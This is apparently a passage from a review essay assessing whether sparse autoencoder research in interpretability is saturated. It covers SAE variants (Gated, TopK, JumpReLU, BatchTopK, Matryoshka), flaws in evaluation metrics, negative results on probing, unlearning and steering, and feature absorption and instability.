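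Shared reading therefore makes an agenda look more saturated than it is. Differences in how easy limitations are to notice have the same effect, because both teams will find the easy ones. Academic incentives have the opposite effect, because a team that wants credit for novelty will leave out what others have already published, which reduces the overlap and inflates the estimated total. For SAEs, the lack of independence is probably the bigger problem. Nanda co-wrote the papers on four of the five best-known variants, so those four can hardly count as independent samples.

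### The trade-off that designers competed on

An SAE should rebuild an activation accurately and use few latents to do it, and these aims conflict. Researchers measure sparsity by the average number of latents active per token. They measure accuracy either by how much of the variance in the activations the reconstruction explains, or by how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Training the same design at several levels of sparsity gives a curve of accuracy against sparsity, and a new design counts as better if it is more accurate at every level.

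This metric is attractive because a computer can calculate it without labelled data or human judges. But it was clear early on that an SAE could get a perfect score without explaining anything. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with one latent, by giving each possible activation its own entry.

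### Five variants from 2024

The sparsity penalty makes the original SAE underestimate how strongly its latents are active. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues split the encoder into a gate, which decides whether a latent is active, and a second part, which estimates its strength. The penalty applies only to the gate, so it doesn't push the strength estimates down. A yes-or-no gate is hard to train because a small change to its weights usually leaves its output unchanged. The team therefore penalised the gate's score before the yes-or-no step, and added a loss term that rewards scores from which the decoder can rebuild the activation. This adds 50% to the computation in each training step.

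Gao's team at OpenAI dropped the penalty. Their TopK SAE scores every latent, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and the scores are 0.3, 2.0, 0.1 and 1.2, it keeps 2.0 and 1.2 at full strength. This lets designers set the sparsity directly instead of trying many penalties to reach it. The team also reduced the share of latents that never fire to 7% in their SAE for GPT-4, far lower than in Anthropic's largest SAE.

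The JumpReLU SAE deals with false positives. A latent's score is often slightly above zero when its concept is absent, and an ordinary ReLU lets such scores through. Lowering all the latent's scores by a constant removes the false positives but also weakens the true ones. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets scores below it to zero and leaves higher scores alone. With a threshold of 0.5, a false 0.3 becomes 0 and a true 2.0 is unchanged, whereas lowering all scores by 0.5 would turn the 2.0 into 1.5. The penalty counts active latents regardless of their strength. Because a count changes in jumps, the team had to use the scores near a threshold to estimate the effect of moving it.

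A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents for every token, however much there is to represent. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the highest activations across a batch of tokens, which fixes only the average number of latents per token. In its test, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in its batch.

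None of these changes was aimed at absorption, a flaw in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes it in a BatchTopK SAE trained on simple artificial data. Nabeshima and Bussmann's team then wrote a joint paper on the Matryoshka SAE, a design they had both invented. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for female words that stopped firing on "Lily" once the dictionary was large enough to include a separate latent for that name. A Matryoshka SAE rebuilds the activation several times with nested dictionaries. The version for Gemma 2 2B uses only the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536, and the loss adds up the errors. The smallest dictionary has little room for a latent about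 Lily, so the general latent has to keep covering her name.

| Variant | Compared with | Reported result on the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | Original design | Similar accuracy with about half as many active latents |
| TopK | Original design, Gated | Better than the original, about equal to Gated |
| JumpReLU | Gated, TopK | Better than Gated, equal to TopK or slightly better |
| BatchTopK | TopK, JumpReLU | Better than TopK, mixed against JumpReLU |
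| Matryoshka | BatchTopK | Slightly worse (70% of variance explained against 72%, at 40 active latents) |

Gains on this metric shrank quickly. Gated SAEs were a large improvement on the original design in April 2024. By July, Rajamanoharan and colleagues called JumpReLU "a mild improvement". Even that may have involved a trade-off, because JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens, which tend to be harder to interpret. The team thought Gated SAEs might already be close to the best possible result without such latents.

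The designs were also converging. Once trained, a JumpReLU SAE, a BatchTopK SAE and the common form of a Gated SAE all multiply the activation by learned weights and discard whatever falls below a threshold. The Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B do the same because they select latents with BatchTopK.

A paper that barely improves the metric can still be useful if it changes what later researchers do. BatchTopK at best matched JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B, but it let researchers choose the sparsity without a compute-intensive search, and other teams adopted it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which proposes another variant, uses BatchTopK for every SAE in its experiments.

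### What a high score can hide

Many SAE papers report accuracy as "loss recovered". Loss here means the language model's error in predicting text. The score compares the loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place (L_SAE) to the loss of the untouched model (L_model) and the loss after setting the activations to zero (L_zero):

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

Setting a whole layer's activations to zero wrecks the model, so L_zero is very high and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the untouched model has a loss of 2.0, the wrecked model 12, and the model with the SAE 2.2. The SAE has recovered 9.8/10, or 98%, of the lost performance. But language models improve slowly as training compute grows. If getting from 2.2 to 2.0 takes ten times the compute, then inserting the SAE hurts the model as much as cutting its training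 compute by 90%.

Gao and colleagues therefore proposed converting the loss into the amount of training compute that would give an equally good model. By this measure, GPT-4 with their SAE inserted matched a model trained with only a tenth of GPT-4's compute, although the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual formula.

Whether an agenda looks saturated depends partly on the scale used. At 98% on the usual scale, the problem looks almost solved, and a variant that reaches 99% looks like a trivial improvement. In the invented example, 99% corresponds to a loss of 2.1. If the loss falls by 0.2 for each tenfold increase in compute, the improvement from 98% to 99% raises the equivalent compute from 10% to about 32%. A reader of the usual scores could conclude that the agenda had little left to gain when most of the gap in equivalent compute remained.

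The conversion requires a curve relating compute to loss for the model in question, which outsiders often don't have. It also doesn't measure how useful an SAE is. The model's own neurons reproduce its activations perfectly without making them any easier to read, and an SAE that badly damages the model may still help researchers find something important.

### Whether the gains carried over

Most of the designers also checked something beyond the trade-off. Gao's team looked for the single latent that best predicted the label in each of 61 classification tasks, and TopK latents generally did better than those of the original design. They also measured whether removing a latent affected only a few of the model's predictions. The Gated and JumpReLU teams asked people to rate how interpretable the latents were. In the Gated study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, raters gave 342 answers on whether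 a latent was interpretable, scored 0 for no, 1 for maybe and 2 for yes. Gated latents averaged 0.13 points higher (confidence interval 0 to 0.26), at best a small difference. The JumpReLU team collected 405 ratings and found Gated, TopK and JumpReLU latents about equally interpretable. The BatchTopK team didn't test interpretability. The Matryoshka paper reported results on absorption, labelled concepts and concept removal from a shared test suite, SAEBench.

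Karvonen's group, which built SAEBench, used it for a much broader comparison. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, including the original and all five variants above, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and scored each SAE on eight metrics. One metric measures whether a single latent can stand in for a labelled concept such as a profession. Another measures whether editing latents can make the model say that Paris is in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

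Part of the progress carried over to other metrics, as every newer design beat the original on four of them, including absorption and the Paris test. But among the newer designs, rank on the trade-off was a poor predictor of rank on other metrics. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK led on the trade-off and Matryoshka came fifth of seven, yet Matryoshka did best on five of the eight metrics in the usual range of sparsity. Larger dictionaries improved accuracy and made individual latents easier to describe, but they also made absorption worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

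In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had helped build SAEBench, audited six of its tests. Two of them, which measure how cleanly researchers can remove one concept without disturbing others, failed badly. Scores on both could fall as an SAE received more training. On artificial data with known features, one of the two ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Matryoshka had won five metrics, including these two, so its lead is less broad than it first appeared. The Paris test and an expanded version of the labelled-concept test did better. Chanin didn't audit the absorption metric.

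The audit also helps explain why the field relied on the trade-off for so long. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, three times each, and checked which of 34 scores could reliably tell them apart. Seven could, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different SAE won in each of the three training runs. A researcher with a small but real improvement might therefore be unable to show it on anything except the trade-off. The gain per variant is weak evidence for or against saturation, because some published gains may be noise and some real gains may have gone unnoticed.

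Making latents easier to understand would be a reasonable goal if it made SAEs more useful. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (October 2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether it does, using 90 SAEs that covered three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability much as Cunningham's group had, by having a language model write and test descriptions of the latents. To measure usefulness, they steered the model with a latent and had a judge model rate whether the output showed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. They combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, so fluent text without the concept scored zero.

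They then compared all 4,005 pairs of SAEs. A pair counted as +1 if the more interpretable SAE also steered better and as −1 if it steered worse. The average, Kendall's tau, was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the interpretability and steering rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was stronger in SAEs with about 50 active latents (0.54) and absent or reversed in those with more than 500. When the team selected the latents that most changed the model's next-word predictions, steering improved by about half, and the correlation with interpretability disappeared.

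This evidence covers only steering. Interpretability may matter far more to someone who reads latents to find out what a model is doing than to someone who steers with them. The study also left out Matryoshka SAEs, the design with the strongest case for having improved something other than the trade-off. Still, steering was one of the main applications people had in mind for SAEs, and interpretability scores did little to predict how well an SAE steered.

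### DeepMind's verdict on its own metric

The Google DeepMind team behind Gated and JumpReLU SAEs later decided that it had measured the wrong thing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team writes that it spent much of 2024 on SAEs and made "significant tactical errors". It thinks it would have progressed much faster by testing SAEs on concrete tasks than by improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. Lower reconstruction error was hard to interpret because nobody knew how low it needed to be for a given purpose. The team learned far more from tasks such as testing classifiers built on SAE latents on unfamiliar data, where they mostly did no better than other classifiers.

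This was harder than it looks in hindsight. The Gated paper had already acknowledged that there was no consensus on how to measure usefulness, and the JumpReLU paper called for tests closer to real applications. The team knew about the problem with its metrics at the time but had no good replacement for them. Testing on tasks isn't a complete answer either, since researchers who optimise hard for one task will end up with a method that fits its quirks, as DeepMind's team acknowledges.

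If the verdict is right, it weakens the case that SAE research was saturated in 2024. Researchers had put a lot of effort into a metric that was not very informative, so a low return on that effort doesn't show what they would have achieved with a better target.

### The case for repeated work

Some of the repetition was also useful. The JumpReLU team had found their design equal to TopK or slightly better on Gemma 2 9B. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, with smaller dictionaries, TopK did better at high sparsity, and most of the differences between designs shrank at lower sparsity. Anyone choosing a design needs to know that the ranking depends on the setting, and a rule against repeating comparisons would have hidden this. Nabeshima and Bussmann's simultaneous work was useful too, because the two versions differed in technical details and their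 agreement made it less likely that the result depended on one team's code.

Matryoshka SAEs are the best evidence that new variants were still worth making. The change takes only a few lines of code. At 40 active latents, it cut the absorption rate from 0.49 for BatchTopK to 0.05, and the SAE needed an average of one latent instead of three to represent a word's first letter. It also explained two percentage points less variance and took about 50% longer to train. Anyone who judged variants only by how well they reconstruct at a given sparsity would have rejected this one, and might have taken its slightly worse score as a further sign that the agenda was exhausted. By late 2024, work on reconstruction did look close to saturated, but work on absorption, a known flaw in the latents themselves, was still producing gains.

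Bussmann and colleagues took this to suggest that many apparent problems with SAEs may have surprisingly simple solutions, but one success is weak evidence for that. A year after the first Matryoshka posts, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) listed flaws that the design still had, including no guarantee that two training runs will reuse the same high-value features.

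## Negative results on practical tasks

Between October 2024 and March 2025, four studies compared SAEs with simpler methods on downstream tasks, meaning those that people can describe without mentioning interpretability. The tasks were detecting harmful requests, classifying text when the data are poor, removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and steering. SAEs lost most of the comparisons. A single failure would mean little because every method is bad at something, but four consistent failures are more worrying if they are independent evidence.

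### When agreement is informative

Suppose (with invented numbers) that SAEs fail a given test 90% of the time if they are of little practical use, and 45% of the time if they are useful for many tasks but not all. A failure is then twice as likely if they are of little use, so someone who started at even odds should put the probability that they are of little use at 2/3 after one failure. Four independent failures are 2⁴, or 16, times as likely, which raises the probability to 16/17, about 94%. But if all four teams used the same badly trained dictionary, the later failures were almost certain once the first had happened, so the probability should stay at about 2/3.

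The tasks also need to differ, because repeated failures on one unsuitable task should count as only one result. The teams should differ too, because people tend to carry their mistakes from one project to the next. The baseline should be something a practitioner would use, but it shouldn't get more data or tuning than the SAE does. There should be some reason to expect the SAE to win on the task, and researchers should make a real attempt to fix its obvious defects before concluding that it lost.

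Even perfect agreement among these results would show only that current SAEs are not useful. Saturation depends on how much further work would add, and a method that fails every test today might pass them after one fix. The most relevant results are therefore those where SAEs still failed after researchers tried to improve them.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, looked for a task that would suit SAEs, had an objective score, and mattered to people outside interpretability. They chose detecting requests with harmful intent, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are wordings that trick a model into complying. The detectors had to work on kinds of data absent from their training set.

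The team had reason to expect SAEs to do well. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few latents is less able to do this. If the latents correspond to real concepts, such as danger or violence, the probe should rely on those and keep working when the data change.

The training data combined harmful prompts from one public dataset with harmless prompts from another. The team added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts. They also paired harmful text with instructions that made the request innocuous, such as asking how many words the text contains, so that alarming vocabulary alone wouldn't identify a harmful prompt. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 for validation. The unfamiliar test set had another 3,850 examples from different datasets, with two new jailbreaks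 and new innocuous instructions.

The linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. (This score is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Probes on a single latent couldn't fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did almost perfectly on new examples of the familiar kind, but they were distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

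They then asked whether the SAEs' training explained the poor results. The Gemma Scope dictionaries for chat models had been trained on general text formatted as user prompts, not on conversations with the model. The team trained new SAEs on chat data and also finetuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped by similar amounts, but finetuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Neither resetting some latents before finetuning nor adding prompts from the task made a clear difference.

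Another experiment suggests that part of the problem was information the SAE had discarded, which mattered mainly when the data changed. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This lowered the score by only 0.0018 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 with a finetuned SAE. The probe had access to every latent's contribution, so picking the wrong latents can't be the whole explanation.

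The test could also reveal a weakness of SAEs much more easily than a strength, because the baseline scored 0.999 and an SAE could tie but not do noticeably better. Smith and colleagues would still have counted a near-tie as encouraging if the SAE probe worked in a different way. They also became less sure of their original argument, and wondered whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe here.

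### Classifying with poor data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test that avoids some of these problems. They collected 113 datasets that each pose a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Because an ordinary probe already works well with plenty of clean data, they made the task harder in four ways. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, flipped up to half of the training labels, and changed the kind of text between training and testing.

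For the first two conditions, they measured what SAEs add to the tools a practitioner already has. They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier, chose the one that did best on validation data, and recorded its test score. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the selection. Adding a candidate can lower the test score. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the best ordinary classifier scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data but 0.88 on test data. The practitioner would pick the SAE probe, and the test score would drop by 0.02.

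Under ordinary conditions the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data it picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, again with no meaningful gain on average. Where labels were wrong or the text had changed, validation data would have been misleading, so the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe, and found that the SAE probe did worse on average.

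In one failure, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 in English, but its score fell to 0.64 when the team translated the test prompts into French. The latent had learned the English phrase and did not activate on the French one. Someone reading its description, which mentioned living rooms, would have had no reason to expect this.

Kantamneni's group also examined a positive result from October 2024, when an Anthropic team reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a biology dataset. Anthropic's probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni's used only the last token. With last-token probes, SAEs beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the group switched the SAE probes to Anthropic's approach on 60 of the datasets, this rose to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When the group added an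 ordinary probe that could also use the whole prompt, the SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

This may not explain every positive result. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss another study that favours SAE classifiers and also used last-token baselines. They point out that it differed from Kantamneni's in its models, its choice of latents and its classifiers too, so nobody knows which difference mattered.

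The finding most relevant to saturation comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who compared probes built on eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original to Matryoshka. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, so fourteen months of design work had produced no clear improvement on this task. This is close to a direct measurement of a low marginal return, but it covers only one task and one kind of effort, and nobody had designed these SAEs for probing.

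### Removing dangerous knowledge

In the earliest of the four studies, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to use SAEs for unlearning, which means removing knowledge that a model has already learned. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Because a model can get about a quarter of these right by guessing, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for the original Gemma 2B and 522 for Gemma 2 2B.

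Whenever a latent related to biology is active, their method sets it to a fixed negative value. They illustrate this with a question about antibiotic resistance in bats and a latent for natural selection and adaptation. When they set the latent to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. The probability began to fall when they set the latent to between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model was just as confident in a wrong answer. The intervention worked for 19 of the 24 orders of the answer options. The model evidently didn't need this latent to answer the question, and changed its answer only when they set the latent to a large negative value.

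The baseline was RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which finetunes a model so that its activations change on hazardous text and stay the same on ordinary text. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE method removed about as much knowledge as RMU. It did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history, but seemed to do less damage to the model's predictions of ordinary web text. The result was mixed, but Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAE training or their intervention would need a large change before the approach could succeed.

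They also tested whether the latents' directions mattered by keeping the biology latents as detectors but pushing the activation along the directions of randomly chosen latents. This worked much worse on Gemma 2 2B but just as well on the older Gemma 2B. In the older model, the SAE may therefore have been useful only for detecting biology text, after which any large disturbance would spoil the answer.

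Other researchers have since changed the intervention. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that conditional clamping works for unlearning. Later methods add a classifier to determine when to intervene, or use the SAE to guide a permanent change to the model's weights. In their survey, Lamsiyah's team warns against ranking these methods by their published scores, because the studies count different questions and measure side effects differently.

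### Steering, and two replies

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for steering and concept detection. In the steering part, a model receives an ordinary instruction and has to work an unrelated concept into its answer. A judge model rates fluency, instruction-following and the presence of the concept, each from 0 to 2, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

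Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, with an average score of 0.894. LoRA, which finetunes a model by training a small set of extra weights, scored 0.615. Adding a direction computed as the difference between two average activations scored 0.239, and SAE latents scored 0.165.

The comparison with prompting is a little unfair to every steering method, since developers train these models to follow instructions. The plain direction is a more informative baseline because it changes the same activations as the SAE, but it also had an advantage. The researchers computed it from labelled examples of the concept, whereas they chose the SAE latent by a description that a language model had written. If that description was wrong, the latent would fail even if the SAE was good. Wu and colleagues cautioned about these descriptions.

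Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) addressed this weakness in *Steering LLMs?* by relabelling latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked which tag this share predicted best. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept up to 50 of the best-matching latent-tag pairs. They steered Gemma 2 9B with each remaining latent at 20 strengths and chose a strength separately for each pair.

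On several forums the relabelled latents matched AxBench's LoRA baseline, though prompting remained better. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random latents with their original descriptions, which did about as badly as AxBench had reported. The model and SAE family were the same, so the improvement must therefore come mainly from choosing and labelling the latents differently.

How much this helps the case for SAEs depends on the comparison. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because tags such as "baseball" are simpler than the old descriptions. But when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the concept appeared in the text, the gap between latents and prompting had mostly closed, which simpler labels alone wouldn't explain. They reran only the SAE and prompting baselines, so the LoRA figure still comes from AxBench and its harder concepts.

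A bigger limitation is that they took their concepts from a shortlist of the latents that worked best. AxBench also drew its concepts from latents, but not from such a shortlist. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find that the dictionary has no good latent for it. They also could have used the tagged posts to compute a plain direction for every tag, but they didn't, so this obvious baseline is still untested on the new concepts.

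The other, more recent reply is Morise (2026), *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, which uses labelled examples of the desired output to build a steering direction from many latents. The task was to make a model write one of seven kinds of question about a topic, such as questions about causes or alternatives. On Gemma 2 9B, the method beat prompting for five of the seven. This is a better result against prompting than Jørgensen and Hansen's, but on a much narrower task. The reported scores are also the best from a range of steering strengths. The rival steering method used an SAE too, so again a plain direction might have done as well.

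### The plain direction on another model

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) makes that missing comparison on a different problem. It measures how well a method can make a model answer in a chosen language. The benchmark has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, so every target language has 2,240 test cases. The score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and the answers' relevance to the question. The main results are for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

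| Method | AxBench, out of 2 (Wu and colleagues) | Language steering, out of 100 (*CLaS-Bench*) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 67.7 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| Plain activation direction | 0.239 | 84.5 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 42.3 |

The plain direction beat the SAE version in all 32 languages. The gap was much smaller in Chinese (97.6 against 85.4) than in Vietnamese (96.9 against 11.3). Other simple methods did less well. The direction from a linear probe scored 48.6, slightly above the SAE, and one from principal components scored 15.1.

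The two leading directions are closely related, which helps in thinking about the gap. Any activation x is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and an error e. Averaging over text in the target language and in the source language, and subtracting, gives

mean difference in x = mean difference in x̂ + mean difference in e

The plain method uses the left-hand side. The SAE method subtracts the average latent strengths and decodes the result, which gives the first term on the right. At the same layer, the two directions therefore differ, apart from their length, only by whatever information about language the SAE leaves in its error. The benchmark adds the current token's error back after steering, so a poor reconstruction of that token isn't the problem.

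This makes missing information a plausible cause, but the benchmark doesn't prove it. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the plain direction was applied at layer 20 and the SAE at layer 25, and that SAEs existed for only five layers. Both methods used a nominal strength of 5, but the SAE method applies it to the latents, where the same number can move the activation by a different amount. They conclude that the whole plain-direction procedure beat the whole SAE procedure, and that it isn't yet known how much of the gap is due to the dictionary. The lack of SAEs for other layers probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because layer 20 also had an SAE, which evidently did no better than the one at layer 25.

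### How independent the tests were

Smith's team said that its own result alone would not have changed its priorities, and that it also relied on the studies of probing, unlearning and steering. The four studies' author lists overlap, so they did not come from four separate groups.

| Study | People shared with Smith's team | SAEs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, harmful requests | – | Gemma Scope, original and finetuned |
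| Kantamneni and colleagues, poor data | Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda | Gemma Scope, with the main results repeated on Llama |
| Farrell and colleagues, unlearning | Arthur Conmy | Gemma Scope, and their own for the older Gemma |
| Wu and colleagues, steering | None | Gemma Scope |
| *CLaS-Bench*, language steering | None | Another group's SAEs for Llama |

Kantamneni and Engels were at MIT, but they did the work through the MATS mentoring programme, with Nanda as the main senior author. Farrell and Lau were also MATS participants, and Conmy was their senior author. AxBench came mainly from Stanford and shares no author with the other three studies, although its acknowledgements include Nanda. In the invented example, four independent failures multiplied the odds that SAEs are of little use by 16. If the three linked studies count as one, the odds are multiplied by only 4, and the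 probability that SAEs are of little use falls from 94% to 80%.

Counting the negative results as one is probably too harsh, because the tasks and most of the researchers were different. The researchers who overlapped had no obvious wish to see SAEs fail. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had designed some of the best-known variants, and with Conmy they had helped to produce Gemma Scope. Their negative results deserve extra weight because they would have gained from positive ones. All the researchers might still share a habit of thought, such as a preference for tasks where someone has already decided what to look for.

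The shared dictionaries are a bigger concern than the shared authors. All four early studies, including *AxBench*, used Gemma Scope, so a flaw in those SAEs could have affected all of them. Kantamneni's repetition on Llama offers some protection, and *CLaS-Bench* offers more because it shares no people, model or dictionaries with the DeepMind group.

Kantamneni and colleagues cite a few successes, including SAE-based methods for removing bias from a classifier and for stopping a model from writing regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. They also cite a negative 2024 study on separating geographical facts, in which SAE latents did worse than neurons. One of its two authors, Atticus Geiger, is also an author of AxBench, so there is overlap even among the critics outside DeepMind's circle.

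### What a failed test leaves open

An SAE probe can miss harmful requests for at least four reasons. Smith and colleagues considered these for their own experiment and guessed that several applied at once.

The task may not suit the method. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, particularly if it reflects the judgement of whoever labelled the data. If so, even a perfect SAE, with one latent for every concept the model uses, might perform worse than a linear probe. This would matter little for discovery, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wanted a practical detector, because they need the concept people care about rather than the ones the model uses.

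A negative result may come from poor training, which leaves the dictionary with missing or badly learned concepts. The improvement from finetuning on chat data shows that this was part of the problem at DeepMind. Researchers may also pick the wrong latents from a good dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen's relabelling suggests that this happened in AxBench. Finally, the method itself may be wrong, if models don't store their concepts as separate directions.

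These explanations have different implications for saturation. If researchers are choosing latents badly, the fix is easy and further work could achieve a lot. The same is true, up to a point, if the problem is training. If the method is wrong, more SAE research will add little, but that would be because its central hypothesis is false, not because the agenda is saturated. The four original studies only partly separate these cases. Smith's team improved the dictionary by finetuning it and still underperformed, but this doesn't show how much of the remaining gap came from training, the choice of latents or the method itself.

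Lamsiyah and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate them better. It would combine several dictionaries with several rules for choosing latents, and give the plain baselines the same labels and as much tuning. If one rule did well with every dictionary, the choice of latents was the problem. Kantamneni's group suggests testing probes on small models trained on board games, where researchers know the true features. If probes built on the true features also failed to beat ordinary probes, probing was never a good test of SAEs.

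Smith's team reasonably argues that if SAEs were a large advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find important tasks on which they outperform other methods, even if the explanation offered for each failure is correct. This argument is stronger than any of the individual results, but it depends on how widely researchers had searched. By March 2025 they had looked mostly at probing, steering and unlearning, which all start from a concept that someone has already named.

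### Flaws in datasets

SAEs did help find flaws in datasets. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, and one of them seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected the formatting and doubted that it would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. The correction also helped the linear probe that later beat the SAEs, so the final scores understate how useful the SAEs were.

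Kantamneni's group tested this use, which the Anthropic team behind the biology result had suggested. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one latent distinguished the two with a score of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. The group then found the same flaw without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and checking where it was most active, which was again on punctuation.

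Their other example was CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A latent that seemed to detect bad grammar kept conflicting with the labels, and it often looked right. The group asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgment differed from the label in 25% of cases. An ordinary probe also flagged this kind of error, but on the mislabelled sentences the latent matched the three models' judgments considerably more often than the probe did. This is probably because the probe was trained on the faulty labels and the latent was not.

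So simpler methods could make the same discoveries, at least once people knew what to look for. SAEs still had a practical advantage, because free tools already let anyone look up what a latent responds to. Kantamneni and colleagues also see an advantage in principle, because an SAE can list several patterns in a dataset separately, while studying a probe's single direction tends to reveal only the most important one. A dataset with three or four hidden flaws would test this better than the ones they used, where a single flaw stood out.

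## Negative results on whether the features are real

Losing to a linear probe shows that an SAE is the wrong tool for one job. Other negative results suggest more basic problems. The features that SAEs aim to find may not exist in the model, or training may be unable to find them. If a model doesn't store its concepts as separate directions, the agenda's problem is a false premise, not the falling returns that mark saturation. If the features exist but today's SAEs miss them, a better training method could still achieve a lot.

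### Latents that go silent

Feature splitting occurs when a broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a latent for cars might become separate latents for taxis, racing cars and so on. This does little harm if the narrow latents together cover every case the broad one did.

In absorption, the broad latent stays in the dictionary but stops firing on cases that a narrower latent has taken over, as the latent for female words did with "Lily". A small example shows why training rewards this. Suppose a model has one feature for words that begin with S, along (1, 0), and another for the word "snake", along (0, 1). The activation for "sofa" is then (1, 0), and the activation for "snake" is (1, 1) because it always has both features.

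If the two latents match the two features, both fire on "snake" at strength 1, and the sparsity penalty applies to a total strength of 2. If the second latent instead points along (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild "snake" by itself, without error, at a strength of about 1.41, so the penalty falls. This requires the S latent not to fire on "snake". The encoder can ensure this by subtracting the second number in the activation from the first, which gives 1 − 0 = 1 for "sofa" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "snake".

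Anyone who read the texts on which the S latent fires would see only words beginning with S, and would have no reason to suspect that the latent misses some of these words. The same kind of gap in a latent for deception could be dangerous, because a monitor built on it would miss one kind of deception every time.

But absorption is not evidence that the features are missing from the model. In the example both features exist by construction, and the SAE gets one of them wrong because the loss rewards the wrong answer. Changing the loss can remove most of the absorption, as it did with Matryoshka SAEs.

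### Different dictionaries from the same model

If SAEs found the model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones, but often they don't. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) describes two results from 2025. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and others showed that latents vary with dictionary size, and argued that latents are therefore not canonical units of analysis. Paulo and Belrose kept the model, data and dictionary size the same and changed only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights, and still got substantially different latents.

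Researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary, so if the latents depend on that size, an SAE alone can't establish how many features a model has. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to list all the features. It matters less for monitoring, which needs only a latent that tracks the right concept well enough, at whatever level of detail.

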